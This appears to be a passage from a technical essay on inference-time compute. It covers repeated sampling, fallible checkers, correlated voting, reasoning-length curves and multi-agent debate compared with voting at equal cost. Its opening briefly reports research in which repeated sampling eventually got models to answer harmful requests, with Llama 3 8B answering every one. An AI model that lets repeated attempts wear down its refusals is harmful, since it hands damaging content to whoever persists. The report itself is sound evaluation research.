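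The researchers checked this on 128 competition mathematics problems attempted by a family of small open models, and on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had tried to get chatbots to answer. On each problem or request, failures fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average over all of them usually followed a power law. The exception was Llama 3 8B, which answered every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts. It had no tail of near-impossible requests, so its failures fell faster than any power law, which fits the explanation.

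An evaluator can use the rule to forecast the effect of more sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a distribution to the success rates of single attempts and calculated the exponent from it. For the same precision on synthetic data, this needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation than extending the average curve.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Few tasks have a perfect checker. A program that verifies formal proofs comes close, but software tests can miss bugs, and a model that judges answers can be wrong. Suppose that a checker accepts a share c of correct answers and a share w of wrong ones. An answer that passes is then correct with probability

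c × p ÷ (c × p + w × (1 − p)).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so making more attempts cannot raise the reliability of an accepted answer. With p = 0.3 and a checker that accepts every correct answer but also a quarter of the wrong ones, accuracy cannot exceed 63%. It rises from 30% with one attempt to 46% with two, 58% with four and 63% with eight, then stays there. Another model that is right more than 63% of the time on its first attempt will beat this system no matter how many attempts the system makes.

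Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured such ceilings on two sets of short programming tasks. They used each task's original tests to choose which programs to accept, and a much longer list of tests to judge whether those programs were correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the original tests but failed the longer list. In one task, a function had to return the positive numbers in a list. One model's function also cut off their decimals, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

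When difficulty varies as well, more attempts can do harm. The paper models this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B. The model solves 58% of the tasks with probability 0.87 and the rest with probability 0.13, and the tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. These are the chances at each attempt, given that the tests have rejected all earlier ones:

| Attempt | Task is hard | Correct program passes | Wrong program passes |
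|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 97% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, and returning nothing does neither, the system should give up after two attempts. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. At ten times the harm, the system shouldn't try at all. The calculation treats attempts as free, so these limits don't depend on the price of tokens.

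The measured results were similar. When a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right answer did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. But for some models, such as Code Llama, the number of wrong answers that passed the tests rose only slowly with more attempts, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. All of these models are old. A stronger model or a better set of tests would raise the ceiling, but only a checker that never accepts a wrong answer would remove it.

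### Votes that share their errors

Without a checker, a system can take a majority vote, but this works only if the correct answer is common among the samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples for each of a set of mathematics problems, and for many of the problems correct answers were rare. A majority vote would discard those answers even though a checker could find them. Letting the model choose among its own samples is no substitute for a checker. In *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026), this did worse than a majority vote over the same eight answers, although the gap nearly closed in the largest of the three small models tested.

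Votes help by averaging out random errors, which works less well when the same errors recur. If each vote has variance v and any two votes have correlation r, the average of n votes has variance v × (1 + r(n − 1)) ÷ n. The average of N independent votes has variance v ÷ N. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that n correlated ones are worth:

N = n ÷ (1 + r(n − 1)).

If the correlation between votes, r, is 0.3, five votes count as 2.3 independent votes and twenty count as 3.0. No number of votes can count as more than 1 ÷ r, or 3.3. Going from five votes to twenty quadruples the cost and adds the equivalent of 0.7 of an independent vote. Reducing the correlation can help more, since five votes with r = 0.1 count as 3.6, more than any number of votes with r = 0.3. A buyer might reduce it by mixing different models, if the others are about as accurate.

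Samples from one model are independent for a given question. Across a test set, however, they tend to be all correct on some questions and all wrong on others, and this shared difficulty is enough to correlate them.

### When voting lowers accuracy

The formula for correlated votes predicts that accuracy levels off as votes are added, but accuracy can also fall. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the other half.

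| Votes | Easier half | Harder half | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 20.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 10.4% | 53.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 5.8% | 52.5% |

Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, whether it is right or wrong. With unlimited votes, the model would get all of the easier half right and all of the harder half wrong, averaging 50%. With a perfect checker, five samples would solve 67% of the harder half, compared with 5.8% by voting.

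Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, analysed this case in general. Going from one vote to three changes the accuracy on a question with success rate p by p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is a gain of 7.2 points when p is 90% and a loss of 9.6 points when p is 20%. Each later step multiplies the gain or loss by p(1 − p) and by a factor that is the same for all questions. Since 0.9 × 0.1 is smaller than 0.2 × 0.8, the gains on the easier questions become negligible before the losses on the harder ones do.

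Accuracy can therefore rise at first and then fall. If 60% of the questions are easy instead of half, accuracy goes from 62.0% with one vote to 62.5% with three and 61.8% with five. Setting the change to zero gives the best number of votes. With a share α of easier questions, on which the success rate is p₁, and a rate of p₂ on the rest, it is roughly

2 × log[α(2p₁ − 1) ÷ ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] ÷ log[p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ (p₁(1 − p₁))].

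This gives 1 for the table above. When 60% of the questions are easy, it gives 2.4, and the nearest odd number is 3. It applies only when p₁ + p₂ is greater than 1. Below 1, the losses shrink faster than the gains, so accuracy either rises throughout or falls and then recovers. The paper's theorem as printed mixes up some of these conditions, but the step-by-step formula in its proof gives the results described here.

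With more than two possible answers, the correct one wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. The researchers saw the reversal with GPT-3.5 on 500 fact-checking questions, where accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls increased from 2 to 1,000. On one question, the model gave the correct answer 34% of the time and a particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so adding votes made the wrong answer almost certain to win. A stronger model would have fewer such questions, but the same problem can occur with any model that consistently favors a wrong answer.

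### The length that a solution needs

A single chain of reasoning behaves differently from a series of samples, because half a solution is usually worth nothing. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, measured this by cutting off five open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, at lengths from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy followed an S-curve, which they describe with the formula

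accuracy = ceiling × g^κ ÷ (g^κ + g₀^κ),

where g is the room for reasoning in tokens, g₀ is the length at which the model reaches half of its ceiling, and κ sets how steep the curve is. For Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, the fitted ceiling is 87.4%, g₀ is 256 tokens and κ is 6.9. These values give an accuracy of 0.7% with 128 tokens, 43.7% with 256, 86.7% with 512 and 87.4% with 1,024.

The value of g₀ reflects the length of Qwen's answers. Its median answer on this test was 264 tokens when it had plenty of room, so the curve mostly shows how often a complete solution fits. The curve flattens because the model stops once it has finished, and the customer doesn't pay for the unused room. A cut-off therefore can't show what happens when a provider's effort setting makes a model reason for longer than it otherwise would.

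Returns along an S-curve increase before they diminish. Suppose that output costs $10 per million tokens and a wrong answer costs 10 cents. Qwen's first 128 tokens would cost 0.13 cents and bring 0.07 cents of benefit, which looks like a waste. The next 128 tokens would cost the same but bring 4.3 cents of benefit.

### Reading against reasoning

In a debate, each agent has to read as well as reason. The theory by Nguyen and colleagues covers the case where both draw on one window of W tokens. If the question and fixed instructions take up q tokens and each message from another agent takes up m, an agent in a group of n has

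g = W − q − (n − 1) × m

tokens left for reasoning. Adding an agent brings in another vote but costs every agent m tokens of room.

The S-curve converts the remaining room into a single agent's accuracy, A. The result of a vote depends on the margin δ between the probability of the correct answer and that of the most common wrong answer. If a share e of the errors falls on that wrong answer, then δ = A − e(1 − A). The group's accuracy rises with δ × √N, where N is the number of independent votes equivalent to the n votes cast, so the best group size maximizes δ × √N.

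The table below applies this to Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics with a window of 2,000 tokens. The question and instructions take up 192 tokens and each message takes up 320, as in the experiments. The values r = 0.3 and e = 0.3 are assumptions.

| Agents | Room for reasoning | One agent's accuracy | Margin δ | Independent votes N | δ × √N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,808 | 87.4% | 0.84 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
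| 3 | 1,168 | 87.4% | 0.84 | 1.9 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 848 | 87.4% | 0.84 | 2.1 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 528 | 86.8% | 0.83 | 2.3 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 208 | 16.8% | −0.08 | 2.4 | −0.13 |

Five agents are best. Adding a sixth leaves each agent with fewer tokens than a typical solution needs, so a wrong answer becomes the most common one and the vote selects it.

To see why there is a best size between the extremes, treat n as continuous and set the derivative of N × δ² to zero. This gives

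(1 − r) ÷ (n × (1 + r(n − 1))) = −2 × δ′ ÷ δ.

The left side is the relative gain in independent votes from a slightly larger group, which shrinks roughly as 1 ÷ n². The right side is twice the relative loss of margin, which grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. If adding agents helps at first, the two sides must therefore become equal before the margin reaches zero, and for an S-curve of this form they do so only once. Higher correlation makes the best group smaller. A larger window allows a larger group, but each additional agent needs at least m more tokens of window.

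When answers are sampled independently and combined by vote, each sample can use the whole window for reasoning. Debate can beat this only if reading one another's answers raises the agents' accuracy by more than the lost space lowers it. In the example, reading would have to raise the ceiling by about 0.6 points with five agents and by 366 points with six, which is impossible. Nguyen and colleagues found no reliable rise in the ceiling, and voting without discussion did at least as well as debate in 93% of their 980 comparisons. In the theory, self-revision does even worse, because rereading the draft takes up space without adding a vote.

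The theory predicts the best group size using only tests of single agents. Groups of the predicted size were on average 1.4 points less accurate than groups of the best size. But the theory treats a model's average accuracy as its chance of success on every question, so it leaves out the reversal that occurs when questions vary in difficulty. It also matters less with a very large context window, because there is then no best size and accuracy levels off at the limit set by correlation between agents. Many current models accept far more text than these experiments allowed, so for them reading other agents' answers mainly adds expense, unless the buyer sets a tight token budget.

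### The value of a computation

The trade-off between thinking and acting is much older than language models. *Do the Right Thing*, a book by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, treats each computation as an action with its own value. That value is the extra benefit expected from deciding with the computation rather than without it, minus the loss from the delay. The formula at the start of this section is a special case in which the only decision is which answer to give.

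Computation is not worth doing if it takes more time than the gain justifies or if it cannot change the result, according to *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a student's summary of a book chapter. If the first three of five votes agree, for example, the last two can't change the result, so they have no value even if a wrong answer would have extremely serious consequences and the model is still quite likely to be wrong.

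High stakes raise the value of any deliberation step that might change the decision, but they don't justify more deliberation on their own. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, a 1989 paper, applied the expected value of computation to a high-stakes medical domain. Its program decided how much effort to put into a problem before acting or turning to another one, based on incomplete knowledge of how well its own methods performed.

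Related research studied anytime algorithms, which always have an answer ready and improve it as long as they run. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveyed ways to control systems built from several of these algorithms, for use where computing the best possible answer is infeasible or too expensive. Majority voting resembles an anytime algorithm because a system can stop after any vote and return the current leader, whereas stopping a single chain of reasoning before it reaches an answer may leave nothing to return.

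The difference affects how a system should decide whether to take the next step. If gains only shrink and each step costs the same, the system can stop at the first step that isn't worth its cost, because no later step will be either. This rule fails on an S-curve. Applied to Qwen's first 128 tokens, it would stop the model just before the most valuable part of its work. The system instead has to compare total lengths of reasoning, which requires a measured curve or some other estimate of how long a solution will be.

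### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Charts of accuracy against tokens often use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress. Suppose that accuracy rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, and that tokens cost $10 per million:

| Tokens per question | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per additional correct answer |
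|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | $0.01 | |
| 10,000 | 60% | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| 100,000 | 70% | $1.00 | $9.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | $10.00 | $90.00 |

Each gain of 10 points takes ten times as many tokens as the one before. The gain from an additional token is inversely proportional to the number of tokens already used, so the thousandth token adds a hundred times as much as the hundred-thousandth.

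Such lines can arise from averaging many S-curves. Suppose a quarter of the questions in a test need between 100 and 1,000 tokens, another quarter between 1,000 and 10,000, and so on up to a million. Each tenfold increase in tokens is then enough to solve another quarter of the questions, so average accuracy rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, even though accuracy on each question rises steeply. Repeated sampling with a checker gives a similar result if success rates are spread over several powers of ten, because a problem with a success rate of 1% takes around a hundred attempts and one with a rate of 0.1% takes around a thousand.

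The line has to bend eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay from a research organisation, points out that the curve for plain repeated sampling also looks roughly straight between about 20% and 80% accuracy. A straight line is therefore not evidence that a model reasons better than brute force. Forethought regards a steeper line or a higher plateau as better evidence of progress than a shift to the left, which only cuts the cost of every score by the same factor. In the table, a tenfold fall in prices would add 10 points at a fixed budget, but the next 10 points would still cost ten times as much.

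For a buyer, the straight part of the curve leads to a simple rule. If accuracy rises by d for each tenfold increase in tokens, the best budget is the one at which another token costs exactly as much as it is worth:

spending per question = d × L ÷ 2.3,

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. In the example d is 0.10, so the buyer should spend 4.3% of the error loss on each question. That means about 4,300 tokens if a wrong answer costs $1 and 43,000 if it costs $10. An error loss ten times as high thus justifies ten times the spending, but it buys only 10 more points of accuracy.

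## Comparing ways of deliberating at equal cost

A buyer with a fixed budget for a question still has to choose how the model will deliberate. Researchers have proposed many methods, such as prompting a model to plan its answer, criticise its draft, reflect on past failures or debate copies of itself. They usually support a new method by showing that it outperforms a single call to the same model.

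This evidence is weaker than it looks. Extra calls often raise accuracy by themselves, since a system can vote over the answers or keep one that passes a check. Most of the proposed methods make extra calls. A gain over a single call may therefore come from the extra calls alone, so it doesn't show that the method's idea helped. The idea may still be a good one, but to find out, a researcher has to compare it with a plainer use of the same budget. This splits the gain into two parts:

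gain over a single call = (method − plain baseline at the same cost) + (plain baseline − single call).

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, applies this split to debates that Choi and colleagues ran in 2025. Over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single call averaged 67.0%, a majority vote over five agents' first answers, given before any agent had read the others, averaged 74.7%, and the full debate averaged 71.5%. Sampling added about 7.6 points, and the discussion then lost about 3.1 while using more tokens, leaving a net gain of 4.5 points over a single call.

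### Retrying, warming and escalating

*AI Agents That Matter* made this argument prominent. In it, Kapoor and colleagues re-tested three programming agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short coding problems. The agents were Reflexion; LDB, which steps through a failed program's execution to find the fault; and LATS, which searches through alternative programs. All three check the model's program against the example tests that come with each problem.

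The researchers added three baselines that contain no such ideas. "Retry" calls GPT-4 up to five times, until a program passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. "Escalation" starts with a small, cheap model and moves up through GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 70B to GPT-4 as long as the tests fail. The results are averages over five runs:

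| System | Accuracy | Cost of 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, single call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, single call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

A single call to GPT-4 dominates both Reflexion and LATS. LDB costs $3.91 more than warming and leads it by a sixth of one problem, which is well within the variation between runs. Warming solves about six more problems than a single call for an extra $0.52, or about nine cents per additional problem. Escalation solves fewer problems than GPT-4 because some of the cheap models' programs pass the example tests but fail the full tests.

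With older versions of the GPT models, complex agents again did no better than the baselines. Escalation scored 87.6%, compared with 86.5% for a single GPT-4 call, at a seventh of the cost. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown that planning, reflection or debugging caused the reported gains on HumanEval. They did not settle whether such methods help with harder programming work.

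### Building an equal-cost baseline

Many questions come without tests, and for these the natural baseline is a majority vote. Mirzaei uses a procedure that gives the accuracy of voting at any budget:

1. Draw 16 independent answers to every question, and record each answer and its number of tokens.
2. Pick N of the 16 at random, take the most common answer, and note whether it is correct and how many tokens the N answers used. Average over 200 such picks.
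3. Repeat for sizes of N from 1 to 16 to obtain a curve of accuracy against cost.
4. Run the method under test on the same questions, and count every token it generates, including critiques, messages and checks.
5. Find the accuracy of the voting curve at the method's own average cost, and subtract it from the method's accuracy.

Picking N answers from a pool of independent ones is statistically the same as drawing N fresh ones. The pool therefore replaces separate runs at each of the eight sizes Mirzaei evaluates, which would together take 52 answers per question. When the method's cost falls between the costs of two sizes, step 5 draws a straight line between them. The true curve usually lies slightly above that line, so this approximation favours the method.

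In one of Mirzaei's tests, three copies of a small model debated school mathematics problems for two rounds. They scored 74.0%, compared with 70.1% for a single sample. But the debate used 2,539 tokens per question, and the voting curve reaches 79.2% with the same number of tokens.

Mirzaei uses a paired bootstrap to put an interval around each such gap. Testing many methods also requires a correction, because at least one method will probably look unusual by luck. The study uses Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05 ÷ m, the next below 0.05 ÷ (m − 1), and so on until one fails.

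A comparison doesn't always need exactly equal costs. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that a baseline rules out a gain if it costs no more than the method and is at least as accurate. To demonstrate a gain, the method has to beat a baseline that costs at least as much.

For debate, the right number of samples is larger than the number of agents. Suppose that K agents debate for T rounds and that, from the second round on, each agent reads the others' latest answers. If the answer makes up a share r of the tokens in one sample and the question makes up the rest, the debate uses as many tokens as

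K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

samples. For three agents and two rounds, this is 7 samples when a 500-token answer follows a 2,500-token case and 11 when it follows a 100-token question.

### Results at equal cost

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) allowed each method about 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question on five sets of mathematics, commonsense and multi-step questions. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, voting generally beat debate and Reflexion on four sets and matched them on the fifth. The first six calls of a six-agent debate are identical to a vote over six samples. Once the agents began reading one another's answers, accuracy rose more slowly than with further voting, and the answers became less varied with each round.

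The one clear exception was Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several partial solutions and drops the unpromising ones. It beat voting by a wide margin on a puzzle about making 24 from four numbers, but only with GPT-4, and it fell far behind with GPT-3.5.

Mirzaei objects that this study used only 100 questions per set and gave no confidence intervals, so many of its differences could be noise. The July 2026 replication used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and 150 questions each from the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH-500. The table gives each method's lead over voting at equal cost, in percentage points. Bold marks differences that remain significant after correction within their column.

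| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at temperature 0 | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan, then solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | | |
| Self-Refine (critique and rewrite) | −6.3 | −6.3 | **−4.7** | −5.1 | **−3.6** | **−6.3** |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | | |
| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | **−9.0** | **−5.3** | −4.2 | **−5.5** | **−10.1** |
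| Model picks the best of eight | **−7.7** | **−8.1** | −4.9 | **−14.1** | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | | |

None of the 36 comparisons shows a reliable gain. Ten show a reliable loss, all of them among the 18 comparisons in which the model judges or rewrites its own work. All 18 differences are negative, though only two remain reliable after a stricter correction across the whole table. The test could typically detect differences of five or six points, so it may have missed modest benefits, especially from debate.

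Reflexion scored well with the smallest model because it never reflected. It retries only when the model judges its answer wrong, and the 1.5B model judged all of its answers correct. Its score was therefore that of a single answer, which uses few tokens. When a method's extra steps run only if the model judges them necessary, evaluations should report how often those steps run.

The absence of any win also depends partly on how unfinished answers are treated. Mirzaei capped each call at 1,024 tokens, and up to 16% of a method's answers on MATH-500 contained no readable result. The cap affects voting less because only some of its samples need to finish. Restricting the comparison to the 109 MATH-500 problems that every method finished with the 7B model moved picking the best of eight from 2.4 points behind voting to 2.7 points ahead (p = 0.024). That restriction excludes the longest problems,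 so neither figure is clearly the right one.

Nguyen and colleagues made 980 comparisons between voting and debate, covering five models, four sets of questions, seven window sizes and groups of two to eight agents. Voting was significantly better in 57% of them and debate in 0.5%, with no significant difference in the rest. These figures make a well-planned debate look worse than it is, because many of the groups were far too large for their windows. Averaged over all settings, voting scored 69.3% and debate 55.0%. With the best group size for debate in each window, voting scored 69.4% and debate 67.8%.

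Other studies found similar results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine published studies includes 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single call. In 53 of them, the gain disappeared when the baseline also drew several samples. Against sampled or budget-matched baselines, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 points less accurate on average. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanic and Fortuna, 2026) compares debate with having agents revise their answers without seeing anyone else's. On a hard set of school mathematics problems, a Qwen model scored 61.0% with 5,396 tokens when it revised alone and 58.8% with 18,240 tokens in debate. On hard multiple-choice questions, a single Ministral agent scored 70.0% with 1,536 tokens when told to work carefully, try several approaches and check the result, while debate scored 62.0% with 28,631 tokens.

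### Evidence in favour of interaction

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached the opposite conclusion about voting and debate. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. They measured cost as estimated computing time, counting both arithmetic and the transfer of data from memory. They also tested a mixture of agents, in which several copies of the model first answer the question. A second layer of copies then reads all the answers and writes improved ones, and a final copy combines the improved answers.

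A single chain of reasoning scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much computation, voting reached at best 68.7%, debate 70.0% and the mixture 71.4%. Voting levelled off at about ten samples, while the mixture kept improving. Self-revision scored below the single chain despite using more computation, which agrees with Mirzaei. Extra computation of any kind helped most on questions the model rarely solved. Accuracy rose by 9.0 points on hard questions and 2.2 points on easy ones.

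This is the best evidence that reading other answers can be worth its cost, but the margins are small. An accuracy near 70% on 1,000 questions has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 2.8 points, although comparing the methods question by question would probably give a narrower interval for the difference between them. The researchers also chose the best configuration of each method on the same questions they used to compare the methods. Voting has one setting, the number of samples, while debate and the mixture each have two, so they had more chances to score high by luck.

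*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate does slightly better than voting on average, because its many wins and losses nearly cancel out. A system that used debate only on the questions where it helps would gain much more, but the low-compute signals tested mostly failed to identify those questions.

### An adaptive debate and its price

A newer approach adjusts the deliberation as it proceeds. In *Learning Adaptive Deliberation Control for Reliable Recognition with Multi-Agent Language Models*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) assign copies of one model the roles of proposer, challenger, arbiter and coordinator. A separate controller monitors signals such as disagreement and recent improvement, and sets how hard the challenger presses or how strictly the arbiter judges. The researchers trained the controller on legal and financial questions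 with a Gemini model in the roles, then used it unchanged with two Qwen models.

They compared this adaptive version with a direct answer and with the same four roles under fixed settings, on 250 questions per task, each run twice. LawQA asks which legal holding fits a case, FinQA requires calculations from financial reports, and MMBench and MMStar ask about images. These are the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

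| Task | Direct | Fixed | Adaptive | Added tokens per net correct answer, adaptive over direct | The same, adaptive over fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawQA | 59.0% | 70.2% | 73.2% | 113,500 | 231,700 |
| FinQA | 57.0% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 139,400 | 291,400 |
| MMBench | 65.6% | 71.0% | 74.0% | 261,300 | 204,100 |
| MMStar | 47.4% | 50.8% | 53.6% | 122,900 | 35,800 |

The adaptive version gained 6.2 to 14.2 points over direct answers, with median token use 14 to 19 times as high. The last two columns show the extra tokens used per additional correct answer, including those spent on questions where nothing changed and on correct answers that deliberation made wrong. On FinQA, for example, deliberation corrected 95 of 500 answers and made 26 wrong. At the invented example's prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, 139,400 tokens cost between $0.28 and $1.39,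 which is cheap if a wrong calculation in a financial report does any serious harm.

These figures also imply that the first step, from direct answers to fixed roles, takes about 82,000 tokens per additional correct answer on LawQA. The second step, to adaptive control, takes nearly three times as many. On the image tasks, the first step takes more tokens per additional correct answer than the second, about 293,000 on MMBench and 195,000 on MMStar. The fixed version therefore lies below the convex hull on these tasks, and a buyer should choose either a direct answer or the adaptive version.

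The most serious omission is a comparison with majority voting at equal cost. With the same number of tokens, a buyer could draw roughly 14 to 19 direct answers and return the most common one, and all four tasks allow such a vote. In Mirzaei's tests, going from one sample to 16 raised accuracy by 3.3 to 13.6 points, a range similar to the gains here. Those tests used smaller models on mathematics, so they don't prove anything about these tasks, but they do suggest that voting alone might account for most of the improvement.

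The comparison with fixed roles has a similar flaw, because the adaptive version always runs at least two rounds while the fixed one may stop after one. The gain over fixed roles on LawQA is 3.0 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.8, so each additional correct answer could use anywhere from about 120,000 to 1.7 million tokens. The figures also leave out the compute used to train the controller, and they don't separate input from output tokens, so nobody can convert them into an exact price.

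Switching to a newer model can help more than adding deliberation. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the next version of the same model, scored 77.2% on LawQA with direct answers, more than Qwen3.5 scored with the full procedure. Adding the procedure to Qwen3.6 lowered its score to 74.8%, although the interval for that change includes zero. On FinQA, the new version alone barely improved accuracy, but adding deliberation to it raised accuracy by 14.4 points.

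### Which costs to equalise

Mirzaei counts only generated tokens, which favours methods that reread a lot of text. Picking the best of eight answers requires a model to read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for each token it generates, while voting requires 0.22 to 0.37. When Mirzaei counted both read and generated tokens, the largest loss in the table grew from 14.1 points to 16.8. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small models that debated for three rounds generated about as many tokens as a vote over nine samples, but used 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long. The debate beat a single agent by up to 6.6 points but had no advantage over the vote.

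Comparing by dollar cost gives an intermediate result, because input tokens cost less than output tokens and cached input costs less still. In the example of 200 cases, a single answer (configuration B) is right 80% of the time for $0.010, and a vote over five samples (D) is right 84% of the time for $0.050. Self-revision (F) is right 82% of the time for $0.0216. A straight line between B and D gives 81.2% at that cost, so F appears slightly better. But if four of the five samples can read the case from the cache, the vote costs $0.032, the line gives 82.1% at F's cost, and F no longer has an advantage. A comparison in dollars should therefore give both methods the same access to caching.

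### Small models and separate windows

Most of the models in these comparisons are small or old. Tree of Thoughts showed that model size clearly matters for some methods, and a stronger model might judge its own work well enough to beat a vote. Mirzaei found little sign of this in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Larger models chose the majority answer more often, which closed the gap with voting, but they were still usually wrong when they chose a different one. On MATH-500, when the 7B model and the majority disagreed and one of them was right, the model was right only a third of the time.

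In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) used more recent models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini families. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, a single agent matched or beat five multi-agent designs on questions that require several facts, unless the researchers impaired its use of the context. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of small models, however, debate beat one long chain by up to 9.9 points. Their single agents could not use the larger budget because they stopped after a few hundred tokens even when they had room for thousands. Voting gave the same advantage as debate without any exchange of messages. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the evidence about small models is only a rough guide to how those models behave.

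Nguyen and colleagues also made agents read and reason within one limited context window, which the theory of reading costs predicts will hurt large groups. Wunderlich and colleagues gave each agent its own context, which may partly explain why the two papers disagree. When Nguyen and colleagues widened the window for Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, voting's lead fell below one point at 6,000 tokens and stayed negligible up to 32,000.

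### Mixed teams and open-ended tasks

Discussion may help a team of different models more than it helps copies of one model. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for identical agents. But mixing models also improves a plain vote by making errors less correlated, so researchers should compare the discussion with a vote among the same models at the same cost before crediting it for the gain. Buyers should also test a vote among several answers from the team's best model, since weaker models can make both the debate and the mixed vote less accurate.

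Voting can't be used for open-ended tasks, such as writing a summary or a letter. Mirzaei acknowledges that Self-Refine was designed largely for such tasks, where a draft can improve in many small ways, and that it may do better on them than on mathematics. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests another baseline for these tasks, which is to generate several independent drafts and then use one more model call to select or combine them. A longer discussion should have to beat this baseline at equal cost. The comparison also needs a measure of quality, and scores from another model may favor length or polish.

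Discussion can give agents new information about the answer when they hold different evidence. If all agents receive the same prompt, their messages can't contain information about the answer that the prompt lacks, although the extra computation may help them use it. If each agent has its own documents, finding the answer may require combining them. Suppose that three agents each hold one binary digit and have to say whether the sum is odd. They need all three digits to find the answer, and any two reveal nothing about it, so voting without communication is no better than guessing.

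Agents that each see only part of the evidence may combine it poorly. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test with an open-weight model, such agents debated a four-choice question and scored below random guessing. If the documents fit in one context window and no rule requires them to be kept separate, giving them all to a single agent is the cheaper design to test first.

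## What longer reasoning buys in current models

A buyer can let a single model work for longer instead of organising votes or debates. A higher reasoning effort makes the model think more in each call, and a larger token budget lets an agent take more steps before the evaluator stops it. In studies from 2025 and 2026, higher effort often improved accuracy little or not at all, but larger budgets brought substantial gains on some kinds of long task.

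### Gains on text and on images

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models without tools, at low effort and at a much higher setting. Its 544 questions are easy for most people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The main score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, so one wrong answer in 16 counts as a failure.

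The table compares five of the models at low effort and at the higher setting. The last two columns give the whole-group score for two types of question.

| Model | Thinking tokens per question | Single answers correct | Whole groups correct | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 94.9% → 97.8% | 74.3% → 92.4% | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 90.9% → 95.6% | 63.1% → 80.5% | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
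| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 79.3% → 91.7% | 35.3% → 67.6% | 43.9% → 85.3% | 35.9% → 55.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 91.0% → 93.4% | 65.5% → 73.7% | 77.7% → 83.3% | 58.3% → 62.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 601 → 13,775 | 92.9% → 92.5% | 70.2% → 68.9% | 85.5% → 93.3% | 62.1% → 47.9% |

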